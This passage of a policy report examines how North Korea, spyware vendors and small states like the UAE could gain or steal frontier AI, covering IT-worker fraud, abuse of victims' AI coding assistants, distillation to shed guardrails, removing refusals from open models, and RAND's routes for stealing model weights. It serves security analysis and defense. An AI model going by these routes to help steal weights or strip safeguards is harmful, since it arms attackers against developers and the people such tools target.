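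The workers steal or buy someone's identity and apply in that person's name. A helper in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so that the worker appears to be logging in from there. One such helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Her operation affected more than 300 American companies and brought in about $17 million. The workers are mostly out of reach, though other countries have begun to act. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes an asset freeze in Argentina and a case in Pakistan against an alleged forger. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned ten more people, according to *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals* (Sokolin, 2026).

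AI has made the scheme easier to staff. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some workers who held jobs at large American companies apparently couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. They used it to prepare for interviews and then to do the work. Guardrails are almost useless against this, because a fraudulent employee asks for the same help with the same code as an honest one. The AI developer has to work out who the user is, which is much harder than spotting a dangerous request.

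Identity checks have a mixed record. KnowBe4, an American company that trains people to recognize scams, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The background check found no problems because the stolen identity belonged to a real American. The new employee started loading malware as soon as the laptop arrived, and KnowBe4's monitoring detected it within the hour. Amazon has done better at the application stage. Its security chief said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, using AI to screen applications and people to verify them.

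The workers have also applied to AI companies. Okta, which sells login systems, studied more than 130 of their false identities in 2025 and noticed a rise in interviews at AI companies since 2023. The workers' job is to collect salaries, and AI companies pay well and hire remotely, so the rise doesn't show that they wanted the companies' models.

### Whether freer AI would have helped the victims

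It is hard to find a point in these cases where a refusal by the defender's AI changed the outcome. Tether and Circle could freeze tokens because they control them. Binance told customers that it lost valuable time during the theft because it had to devise a procedure for revoking access. A one-hour delay on very large transfers would probably have saved more money than any AI model, though customers dislike waiting and exchanges compete on speed.

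The most likely exception is the malware that Binance's security software missed. If the engineer had asked a capable model whether the coding test was safe to run, it might have spotted the malware. Guardrails could have made the model refuse the request as malware analysis, but an ordinary commercial model would probably answer such a mild question.

The hackers turned Binance's internal AI tool against the company, probably because it could reach systems that the engineer's computer couldn't. Google has seen a suspected North Korean group do something similar at other cryptocurrency companies, abusing the victims' own AI coding assistants to spread malware, according to *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026). These companies needed stricter limits on what their AI tools could access, as distinct from what the tools would discuss.

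North Korea's own use of AI in its break-ins looks fairly modest so far. In a campaign called FaceStealer, its hackers stole over $400 million in 18 months by luring people into fake video meetings, pretending there was a sound problem, and offering a "fix" that installed malware. They sometimes used AI to imitate well-known figures in the industry, but more often they played webcam recordings of earlier victims to target those victims' friends.

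### Would North Korea steal a model?

North Korea has stolen money and military technology, but whether it would steal an AI model's weights is a matter of inference. Weights are harder to sell than the cryptocurrency ether, which almost anyone will accept. Few buyers could use a stolen model, and the first one could resell copies and undercut the thief. North Korea could instead threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid, as criminal extortion groups do with stolen files.

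A better reason to steal a model would be to use it. North Korea's hackers can already run open-weight models with no guardrails, so stolen weights would help them only as far as the best restricted model is better than those. Even a small improvement could matter a lot to an organization that can make billions from one extra break-in. The military might want the model as well. South Korea's intelligence agency has accused North Koreans of posing as recruiters to get technology from employees of defense companies, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025).

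North Korea's opportunity to steal weights is harder to judge. RAND lists planting job candidates and compromising suppliers among the ways to steal them, and North Korea has done both for years. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible such methods are, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious danger. A remote contractor using a false passport wouldn't normally get access to the weights. But the hackers reached the wallets even though the job-hunting engineer at Binance wasn't the person they ultimately needed.

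Attacks through software suppliers are already happening. The FBI says that North Korean hackers have targeted the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software, and AI companies build on the same software as everyone else. According to Google, North Korean hackers compromised axios, a very popular package, in March 2026.

Model weights are harder to steal than cryptocurrency because of their size. A thief needs only a few valid signatures to empty a wallet, whereas the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and RAND expects copying that much data to be easier to notice or block. Speed wouldn't help the thief as it did at Binance, where the theft was mostly over before anyone understood what was happening.

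Running the model looks like the smaller obstacle. Sanctions make it difficult to import the necessary chips, but North Korea could rent them through intermediaries abroad. It already has people who could arrange this. The US Department of the Treasury describes a North Korean company that has teams of IT workers in two Chinese cities and uses Chinese nationals to handle its banking.

North Korea probably could steal weights from a careless developer, and would probably try if that looked about as easy as robbing an exchange. For now, robbing exchanges brings in more money, and brings it in immediately. The $2.4 billion that nobody could freeze after the Binance theft would cover the budgets of two OC5 operations, which changes the earlier picture of a state that could barely afford one. But OC5 also requires expertise and access that North Korea can't buy quickly at any price.

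## Small states that buy models, chips and hackers

North Korea steals partly because hardly anyone may legally sell to it. A small state with money and good relations with Washington can hire experienced hackers, license a leading AI model and buy chips to run other models itself. If no supplier will provide the model it wants, it can download an open-weight one or try training its own on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has used most of these routes.

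### Project Raven

Project Raven, a hacking unit that spied for the UAE, relied heavily on more than a dozen former US intelligence staff. Reuters reporters Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman exposed it in January 2019. The Americans helped the UAE hack militants, other governments and human rights activists who criticized the monarchy. They looked for weaknesses, built or bought tools and helped monitor targets, while an Emirati usually launched the attack.

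In 2016 and 2017 the unit used a tool called Karma, which could break into an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. MIT Technology Review later reported that the UAE had paid $1.3 million for the exploit and that an American company, Accuvant, had made it. That is more than the whole budget RAND assumes for an OC3 operation. By the end of 2017, Apple's security updates had made Karma much less effective.

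The Americans first worked for CyberPoint, a Maryland contractor with US permission to help the UAE. In 2016 the UAE moved the work to an Emirati company, DarkMatter, and many of CyberPoint's staff took jobs there. In 2021 three former members of the team agreed to pay a total of about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. The US Justice Department said they had worked without an export license despite several warnings that they needed one.

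CyberPoint's license didn't restrain the UAE for long, because the UAE could hire CyberPoint's people. The penalties came years later and fell on individuals, not on the government that employed them. But hiring people was risky for the UAE, because one of them, the former National Security Agency (NSA) analyst Lori Stroud, told Reuters what the unit had done. A state that can give more of this work to an AI model needs fewer people who might reveal it.

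### What OpenAI provides to the UAE

In May 2025 the US and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists the partners as G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

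The partners announced that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In a May 2025 statement on its national partnerships, OpenAI said nobody would get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It also promised a risk review before each new deployment, because some advanced models might be too dangerous for certain locations. Because OpenAI keeps control of the weights, the UAE can use a model that runs on Emirati soil but can't copy it or retrain it as it likes.

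By August 2026, OpenAI could process Emirati businesses' requests inside the UAE, but only with GPT-5.2, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* notes that the newer GPT-5.6 models didn't support this. OpenAI's reasons may have been technical rather than security-related, but an organization that won't send its data abroad still has to use the older model.

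OpenAI is also adapting ChatGPT for the Emirati government. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that this version will use the local dialect and may restrict some content. Someone who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. Following that line would be hard to reconcile with the localization principles OpenAI published the same day, which allow changes to language and tone but not to "the substance or balance of facts presented."

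Those principles govern what the chatbot tells its users but don't settle how an Emirati intelligence agency could use it, and the contract isn't public. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) gives more detail about its agreement with the US Department of War, which bans mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says its broader principles apply to all its national security partners, but doesn't say whether its contracts with other governments contain the same three bans.

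The UAE was also missing from the list of governments that had joined OpenAI's trusted access program for cybersecurity by July 2026. The list included Australia, Japan, Poland, five other countries and European Union institutions. As an OpenAI customer, the UAE therefore faces much the same limits as an ordinary restricted defender.

### Downloading a model instead

No supplier can enforce such limits on an open-weight model that a state runs on its own machines. Fortune (2025) reports that G42's technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, has suggested using open models for some government services when other options cost too much. He also said of the OpenAI deal, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get." Red Hot Cyber reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, disagrees and argues that a country has no sovereignty without open source.

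The UAE already modifies open models. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released a reasoning model called K2 Think. They built it by further training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download for free.

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 series, and they are some months behind the best closed models. There are also American open-weight models, and OpenAI recommends its own to governments whose data can't leave the country.

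A state could remove most of these models' limits. Filters that run on the developer's servers don't come with the download, and the state could train away the refusals. It could also train the model on its agencies' records to make it better at their work. It would be much harder to add knowledge that the developer left out of the original training, or to make a mediocre model as capable as a leading one.

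A developer can't take back a model once a state has downloaded it. NTIA warned that countries of concern could use open models for target recognition and other military and intelligence work, including in places with poor network connections.

### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

To distill a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful. The developer doesn't need the original weights and can decide which guardrails, if any, the copy will have.

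In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), says the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also says Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

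American AI companies block customers in China, so the six companies allegedly went through a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass requests on to an American model and make it hard to trace who sent them. They also used cloud providers and other intermediaries that hide users' details. They saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. If an American company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The Chinese companies also tested the quality of the answers, in case the American companies had started to tamper with them.

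The agencies advise AI companies to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, to share what they find, and to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers could hurt honest defenders. A security team that opens an account during an intrusion and uploads thousands of log files might look like a copier, and it would have no way of knowing that its answers had become less reliable. If the model refused to answer, the team would at least know to look for help elsewhere.

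Some of the advisory's evidence is weaker than the rest. It says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those two models until August and September. Either the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models or some of the dates are wrong. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the basic accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters in November 2026 that distillation was one factor among several.

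All six companies belong to a great power, not to the middle tier. They employ many skilled researchers and can draw on a large domestic industry. Could a smaller state do the same?

A small state could afford the data. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $125,000, an eighth of the budget RAND assigns to an OC3 operation. The state could use the same resellers and start from a free open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. The scarce resource is people who know which questions to ask, how to discard bad answers and how to train the model. The UAE probably has enough of them, but many small states don't.

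The copy would also have gaps, because when Fable's filters block a request for an exploit, the copier gets none to learn from. A distilled model could still learn general programming and reasoning, which are useful for hacking, and the state could then add its own material.

But most small states have little reason to go to this trouble, because the Chinese companies have already done it. If a state downloads a model that Moonshot trained on Fable's answers, it gets some of Fable's ability without Fable's filters, and it doesn't have to deal with a reseller.

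### Chips for the UAE and Malaysia

A state that wants to run a large model privately needs advanced chips, most of which fall under US export controls. In July 2026 the US government made them much easier for the UAE to buy. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces, no longer need a license for advanced AI chips.

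State-owned companies and government contractors don't share this exemption, so a company like DarkMatter would need its own approval. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval until April 6, 2027. They will lose it after that unless they have become American companies or successfully applied to keep it.

The US treats Malaysia very differently. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began to require permits for anyone re-exporting American AI chips, partly to show Washington that it could stop smuggling. The US government still included Malaysia in a stricter rule in November 2026, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up somewhere else.

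| Buyer or use | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No license needed | License needed |
| Local AI companies | G42 and Core42 exempt for now; others need approval or a license | License needed |
| American companies | Eight named companies and their subsidiaries exempt | Exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements |
| Data centers that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | License needed | License needed |

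The risk of diversion alone can't explain the difference between the UAE's treatment and Malaysia's, because the UAE is a major chip hub with a history of business with China. The July rule cites the UAE's military cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and Malaysia can't offer anything similar. How much a small state can buy seems to depend at least as much on its relations with Washington as on its own controls.

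### The limit on renting chips

The November rule also restricts renting computing power. Chinese companies had been training models over the internet on American chips in foreign data centers, so they didn't have to import the chips. Data centers now need a license to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Those that already have such customers must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

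The restriction applies above a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is the trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold.

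| Task | What about 760 H100s could do |
|---|---|
| Run a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter | More than 40 copies at once, with 16 chips for each |
| Train such a model further on five billion tokens | About an hour in theory, if it uses 32 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K2 does |
| Train a model like DeepSeek-V3 from scratch, using DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip-hours | About five months |

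These calculations are rough, and real projects involve many failed attempts. But the calculations suggest the threshold mainly restricts companies that want to train leading models, which take far more computing power than DeepSeek-V3 did in 2024. A hacking unit that wanted to run an open-weight model, or to train away its refusals, could stay well below the threshold.

The November rule mostly limits what the UAE can sell. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to export AI services, and critics of the July rule feared that Emirati computing power would be rented to Beijing (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). G42's approval to buy chips doesn't exempt it from the November rule, because the July rule kept controls on how buyers use the chips. The November rule doesn't stop an Emirati agency from using Emirati chips itself.

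### Whether suppliers can restrain a buyer

Dependence on American suppliers has already changed G42's behavior once. In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it couldn't keep working closely with both sides. G42 needed American chips, and the US government had clearly objected to Chinese equipment.

Small states can still lose access to the models and chips they buy. OpenAI could cut off a government that had built its services around ChatGPT, and Washington could let G42's chip approval lapse. The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 showed how abruptly the US government can act. Its power over approvals gives it a way to punish misuse, though Sherwood News finds it problematic that Washington would in effect approve another country's "sovereign" AI.

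Whether it would do so over hacking is less certain. Spying on an Emirati activist doesn't directly threaten American interests, whereas Chinese equipment in G42's data centers did. The July rule includes praise for the UAE's export controls but no mention of Project Raven. The rule even makes it easier to send the UAE some cybersecurity products (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*). The license exception for these products covers some hacking tools, but exporters can't use it if they know the buyer plans to break into systems without permission.

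The UAE also has influence over its suppliers. MGX, an Emirati investment company backed by G42, owns part of OpenAI. In early 2026, OpenAI was looking for another $50 billion from investors. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. If OpenAI suspected an Emirati security agency of misusing its model, it might have to confront one of its investors.

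MGX also has links to the US president's family. It paid for a $2 billion investment in Binance with a cryptocurrency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In the July rule, the US government promises to look favorably on applications to export chips that involve MGX, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about it. None of this proves that the government made the promise in return for the investment. But Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls.

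OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argues that working with undemocratic governments can make them more open. Critics reply that Americans made the same argument about trade with China twenty years ago. Even if Kwon is right, such a change would take years to reach an intelligence agency, and OpenAI would have to recognize misuse in the meantime. That could be hard, because a request to work out whom someone met last month could come from a detective or an agency hunting dissidents. OpenAI also says in its principles for security work that it "is not a government oversight body."

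The biggest weakness is that OpenAI's terms cover only OpenAI's models. The Emirati defense ministry can now buy chips without a license and run an open-weight model on them. US controls on how buyers use the chips still apply, but Washington would have to detect misuse without an AI company there to notice it. The November rule also abolished the US export category for model weights. The government had never enforced it, so this changes little in practice, but OpenAI's own policy is now the main reason the UAE doesn't have the weights of OpenAI's best models.

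Contracts can therefore keep a buyer like the UAE from freely using the strongest models, but not slightly older ones. The delay helps a defender who spends those months using a better model to find and fix flaws, but it does much less for an activist whose phone is already out of date.

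## How well AI companies protect their model weights

OpenAI can keep the weights of its best models from the UAE only as long as nobody steals them. A thief could run the stolen model without guardrails, while most defenders would still have the guarded version. If the company had not released the model, defenders would have no version of it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of a "Model 2" that the company had no plans to release.

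RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### What each security level requires

RAND worked with experts to list the minimum measures for each of its five security levels.

SL1 should stop amateurs. It mostly consists of measures any well-run company can buy, such as commercial security software and logins that need more than a password. SL2 should stop most professional hackers who aren't making a special effort. A company at SL2 keeps its weights only on servers, tracks the copies and has outsiders test its security. It may still have little protection against its own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at this level.

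SL3 should stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee. A company at this level has to assume that attackers already have some way in, such as a zero-day or a job at the company. It therefore keeps the weights on dedicated machines and gives very few people access, and only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. It also has to check its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

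SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by foreign intelligence agencies. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as protection that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The difference between SL3 and SL4 matters most for middle-tier groups, because they operate at both OC3 and OC4.

### How experts scored 38 ways to steal weights

RAND listed 38 routes that could help someone steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It then asked experts how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. Of the 32 experts interviewed for the study, 14 worked at leading AI companies and six worked on national security for a government.

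| Route | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having many zero-days available at once | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of sensitive data | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting past a building's access controls | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using leverage over the organization | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
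| Attacking through a supplier's services or equipment | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking employees | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Only the first six routes in the table have scores that rise by two points between OC3 and OC4. Most of them depend on things a state has and a gang usually lacks, such as access to phone networks or the patience to place someone in a job. Fourteen of the 38 routes, including bribery and extortion, are no easier at OC4 than at OC3.

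The average score rises more between OC2 and OC3 (from 1.6 to 2.7) than between OC3 and OC4 (from 2.7 to 3.4). A lone professional (OC2) has a better than 60% chance of succeeding on only two routes, compared with 13 for a criminal syndicate (OC3) and 18 for an OC4 operation. State support adds fewer routes than a syndicate's money and staff do, but some of those it adds are very hard to block. Eight routes score 1 at OC3 and higher at OC4, so a company moving from SL3 to SL4 has to start defending against all eight.

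These scores don't give the odds of stealing a leading model. They assume the victim is an average technology company at SL1, and AI companies should be harder to attack. RAND also counts a route as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. If a theft takes three steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the whole plan works about 34% of the time. But a patient thief can improve those odds by trying several routes and retrying the ones that fail.

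The scores are also expert judgments that RAND collected by 2024, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed about spies, suppliers and physical access. Their opinions differed especially widely on who has many zero-days available at once, so this is one of the least certain differences between OC3 and OC4, even though it is one of the clearest.

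AI has probably changed some of the scores since then. RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very quickly, including tricking employees and all five that are specific to AI systems. It didn't mark finding zero-days, though AI models have since become very good at it. RAND gave criminals a 1 for placing a job candidate, but AI has helped North Koreans who could barely code to hold programming jobs. A criminal group could presumably copy the method.

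CyberScoop summarizes Anthropic's September 2026 findings as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. That may be too strong, but it is a good reason to think OC3 operations have moved closer to OC4 where skill was the obstacle, though AI doesn't give a gang access to a phone company's network.

Some routes have always been cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Someone still has to get the cable into the right office, but a visitor or a bribed cleaner could do that. Experts gave this kind of attack a 4 at both OC3 and OC4.

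The experts' score for an armed break-in might also be too low for a cartel. They gave OC3 groups a 1, partly because the scores reflect whether attackers would be willing to take the risk. Cartels take such risks in Mexico, though they seem much less willing to provoke the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic has published an unusually specific list of the attackers it tries to stop. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, the security standard the company adopted in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 overlaps with RAND's SL3 but isn't the same standard.

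ASL-3 covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, some insiders, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes about ten non-state groups "with state-level resourcing or backing" that can develop new attack chains using zero-days, as well as state programs that specifically target Anthropic.

Anthropic doesn't name the ten, but the description fits NSO Group and its 140 researchers well.

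| Middle-tier group | Does ASL-3 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ransomware organization | Yes, in almost all cases |
| Spyware vendor | Probably not, if it can build its own zero-day chains |
| Drug cartel | Yes for most hacking, but only partly for bribes and threats |
| Smaller state | Only if it attacks many targets indiscriminately |

Whether Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers cartels depends on which employee they corrupt. The standard covers "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones, whom Anthropic defines by their access rather than their skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore covers a cartel that threatens a receptionist, but not one that threatens an engineer who works with the weights.

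That makes ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team, who could easily have the kind of access that ASL-3 excludes.

Anthropic excluded the strongest groups because it judged that Opus 4 wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. Its main concern then was that someone with a basic scientific education might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. A state weapons program already has experts, so it would gain less. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, wouldn't help well-resourced groups produce new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It called the overall risk of such weapons low but substantially uncertain.

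The argument is weaker for hacking. A spyware vendor that stole Mythos's weights could immediately use the model to look for flaws in phones, without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models.

Anthropic's position had hardly changed by August 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its risk report that month, said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Opus 4. Sophisticated insiders and state hackers with new zero-day chains were still "out of scope". Anthropic added that no leading developer met that standard, and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

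### Making weights slow to copy

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, a thief would need a long time to copy them.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte.

| Speed at which data can leave | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
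| 1 megabit per second | 3 months |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

North Korea's hackers were inside Binance for about five months, so even limiting outbound data to one megabit per second wouldn't stop a group that could stay hidden that long. But it would give the security team three months to notice the theft, compared with about 20 minutes at Binance. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary, but expected them eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights undetected.

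The company also thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. That is difficult for a model with paying customers, because it has to answer them over the internet. It should be easier for an unreleased model, but Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding and other work, so it has to connect to many of the company's computers.

Another control requires a second person to approve access to the weights. The employee requesting access has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the access expires automatically. Hackers could still get around the approval by changing what the second person sees, as they did at Bybit.

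These were among more than 100 new controls. Anthropic also had 5.2% of its employees working on security or closely related jobs, just above its own 5% minimum.

### The reviews of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources were two people who knew the results, according to *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters couldn't independently verify the story.

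Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outsider can't easily tell how fast data can leave the company's servers or how many engineers can request access to the weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also points out that the ratings apply to the companies, not to particular models. A company might protect its newest model much better than its older ones.

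But lack of access can hide weaknesses as well as strengths, and Anthropic had already admitted in August that its security wasn't good enough against the most capable attackers. People with full access can miss things too. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its data-labeling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They made unauthorized use of several models, including Mythos Preview, which was one of the company's most capable at the time.

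The contractors could get in for several weeks, and could reach Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company has since written that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Those platforms are the systems these contractors worked on.

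Nobody stole any weights in that case, and Anthropic could revoke the access, which it couldn't have done with a stolen copy. Still, a few contractors used a restricted model without any of the resources RAND associates with a criminal syndicate. A group that only needs a strong model for two weeks might find a supplier's employee much easier to recruit than an Anthropic engineer.

Most coverage of the reviews was about China, but a company that can't reliably stop OC4 operations is also exposed to North Korea, many other foreign intelligence agencies and the best spyware vendors. If the companies are slightly below SL3, a determined ransomware group might also be able to steal their weights, though SL3 isn't defined precisely enough to estimate how likely that is.

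In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Rosen thinks better security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND consulted in 2024, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

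A company that slows down for security may fall behind a competitor that doesn't, so neither seems to have much incentive to go first.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Thieves may also want a company's techniques for making AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights". From 2012 to 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months thanks to better techniques, which is roughly a threefold improvement each year.

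An insight may be short enough to explain over lunch, so limits on outgoing data don't protect it. It also exists in many places, including code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. The study lists 44 ways it could get out. The experts rated the risks from spies, careless staff and poor procedures as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. In the 2024 study, amateurs scored only a 1 for bribery and extortion, but they may not need to bribe anyone to get an insight, because researchers sometimes reveal insights in conversation or at conferences.

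The main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The first two levels of protection for insights require little more than good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a program to detect disloyal insiders. The fourth and fifth would change how a company works by adding shielded facilities, government-style background checks and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

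Most middle-tier groups don't train leading models, so they would have little use for a better training method except to sell it or threaten to publish it. The UAE could use one itself.

Other discoveries could be useful to far more groups. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A method for breaking encryption might fit in a few pages, and a group that robs cryptocurrency exchanges might value it more than it would value the model that found it.

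The strongest protections can take years to build, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any company that might eventually need SL4 or SL5 to start planning its buildings, vetting and supplier checks now. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help. AI companies release new models every few months, so a company could easily have a model that needs SL4 long before its security reaches that level.

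AI companies can hire security staff faster than they can build secure facilities. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. People with this background know how intelligence agencies recruit and deceive employees, which helps a company defend against attacks through its staff, but they can't replace secure facilities that haven't been built yet.

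### What it costs to run stolen weights

According to RAND, to use stolen weights a thief also needs enough computing power and the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about a terabyte of fast memory on AI chips. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1.13 terabytes, barely enough to hold the model. A newer server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves about 1.3 terabytes for working memory, where the server stores what each AI agent has read and written so far.

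If each agent needs 10 gigabytes of working memory, one B300 server, at an assumed price of $500,000, could run about 130 agents at once.

| Agents working at once | Servers | Cost of the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 130 | 1 | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | 8 | $4 million |
| 10,000 | 77 | $38.5 million |

Electricity, networking and staff would cost extra, and agents slow down as more of them share a server. The actual numbers also depend on the model's size, which companies rarely disclose for their best models. A model with five trillion parameters would need three of these servers just to run. A thief could compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of quality.

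Even so, a single server fits within RAND's $1 million budget for an OC3 operation. Renting one would cost less at first, about $23,000 a month for eight chips at an assumed $4 per chip per hour, but the machine's owner might discover the stolen weights.

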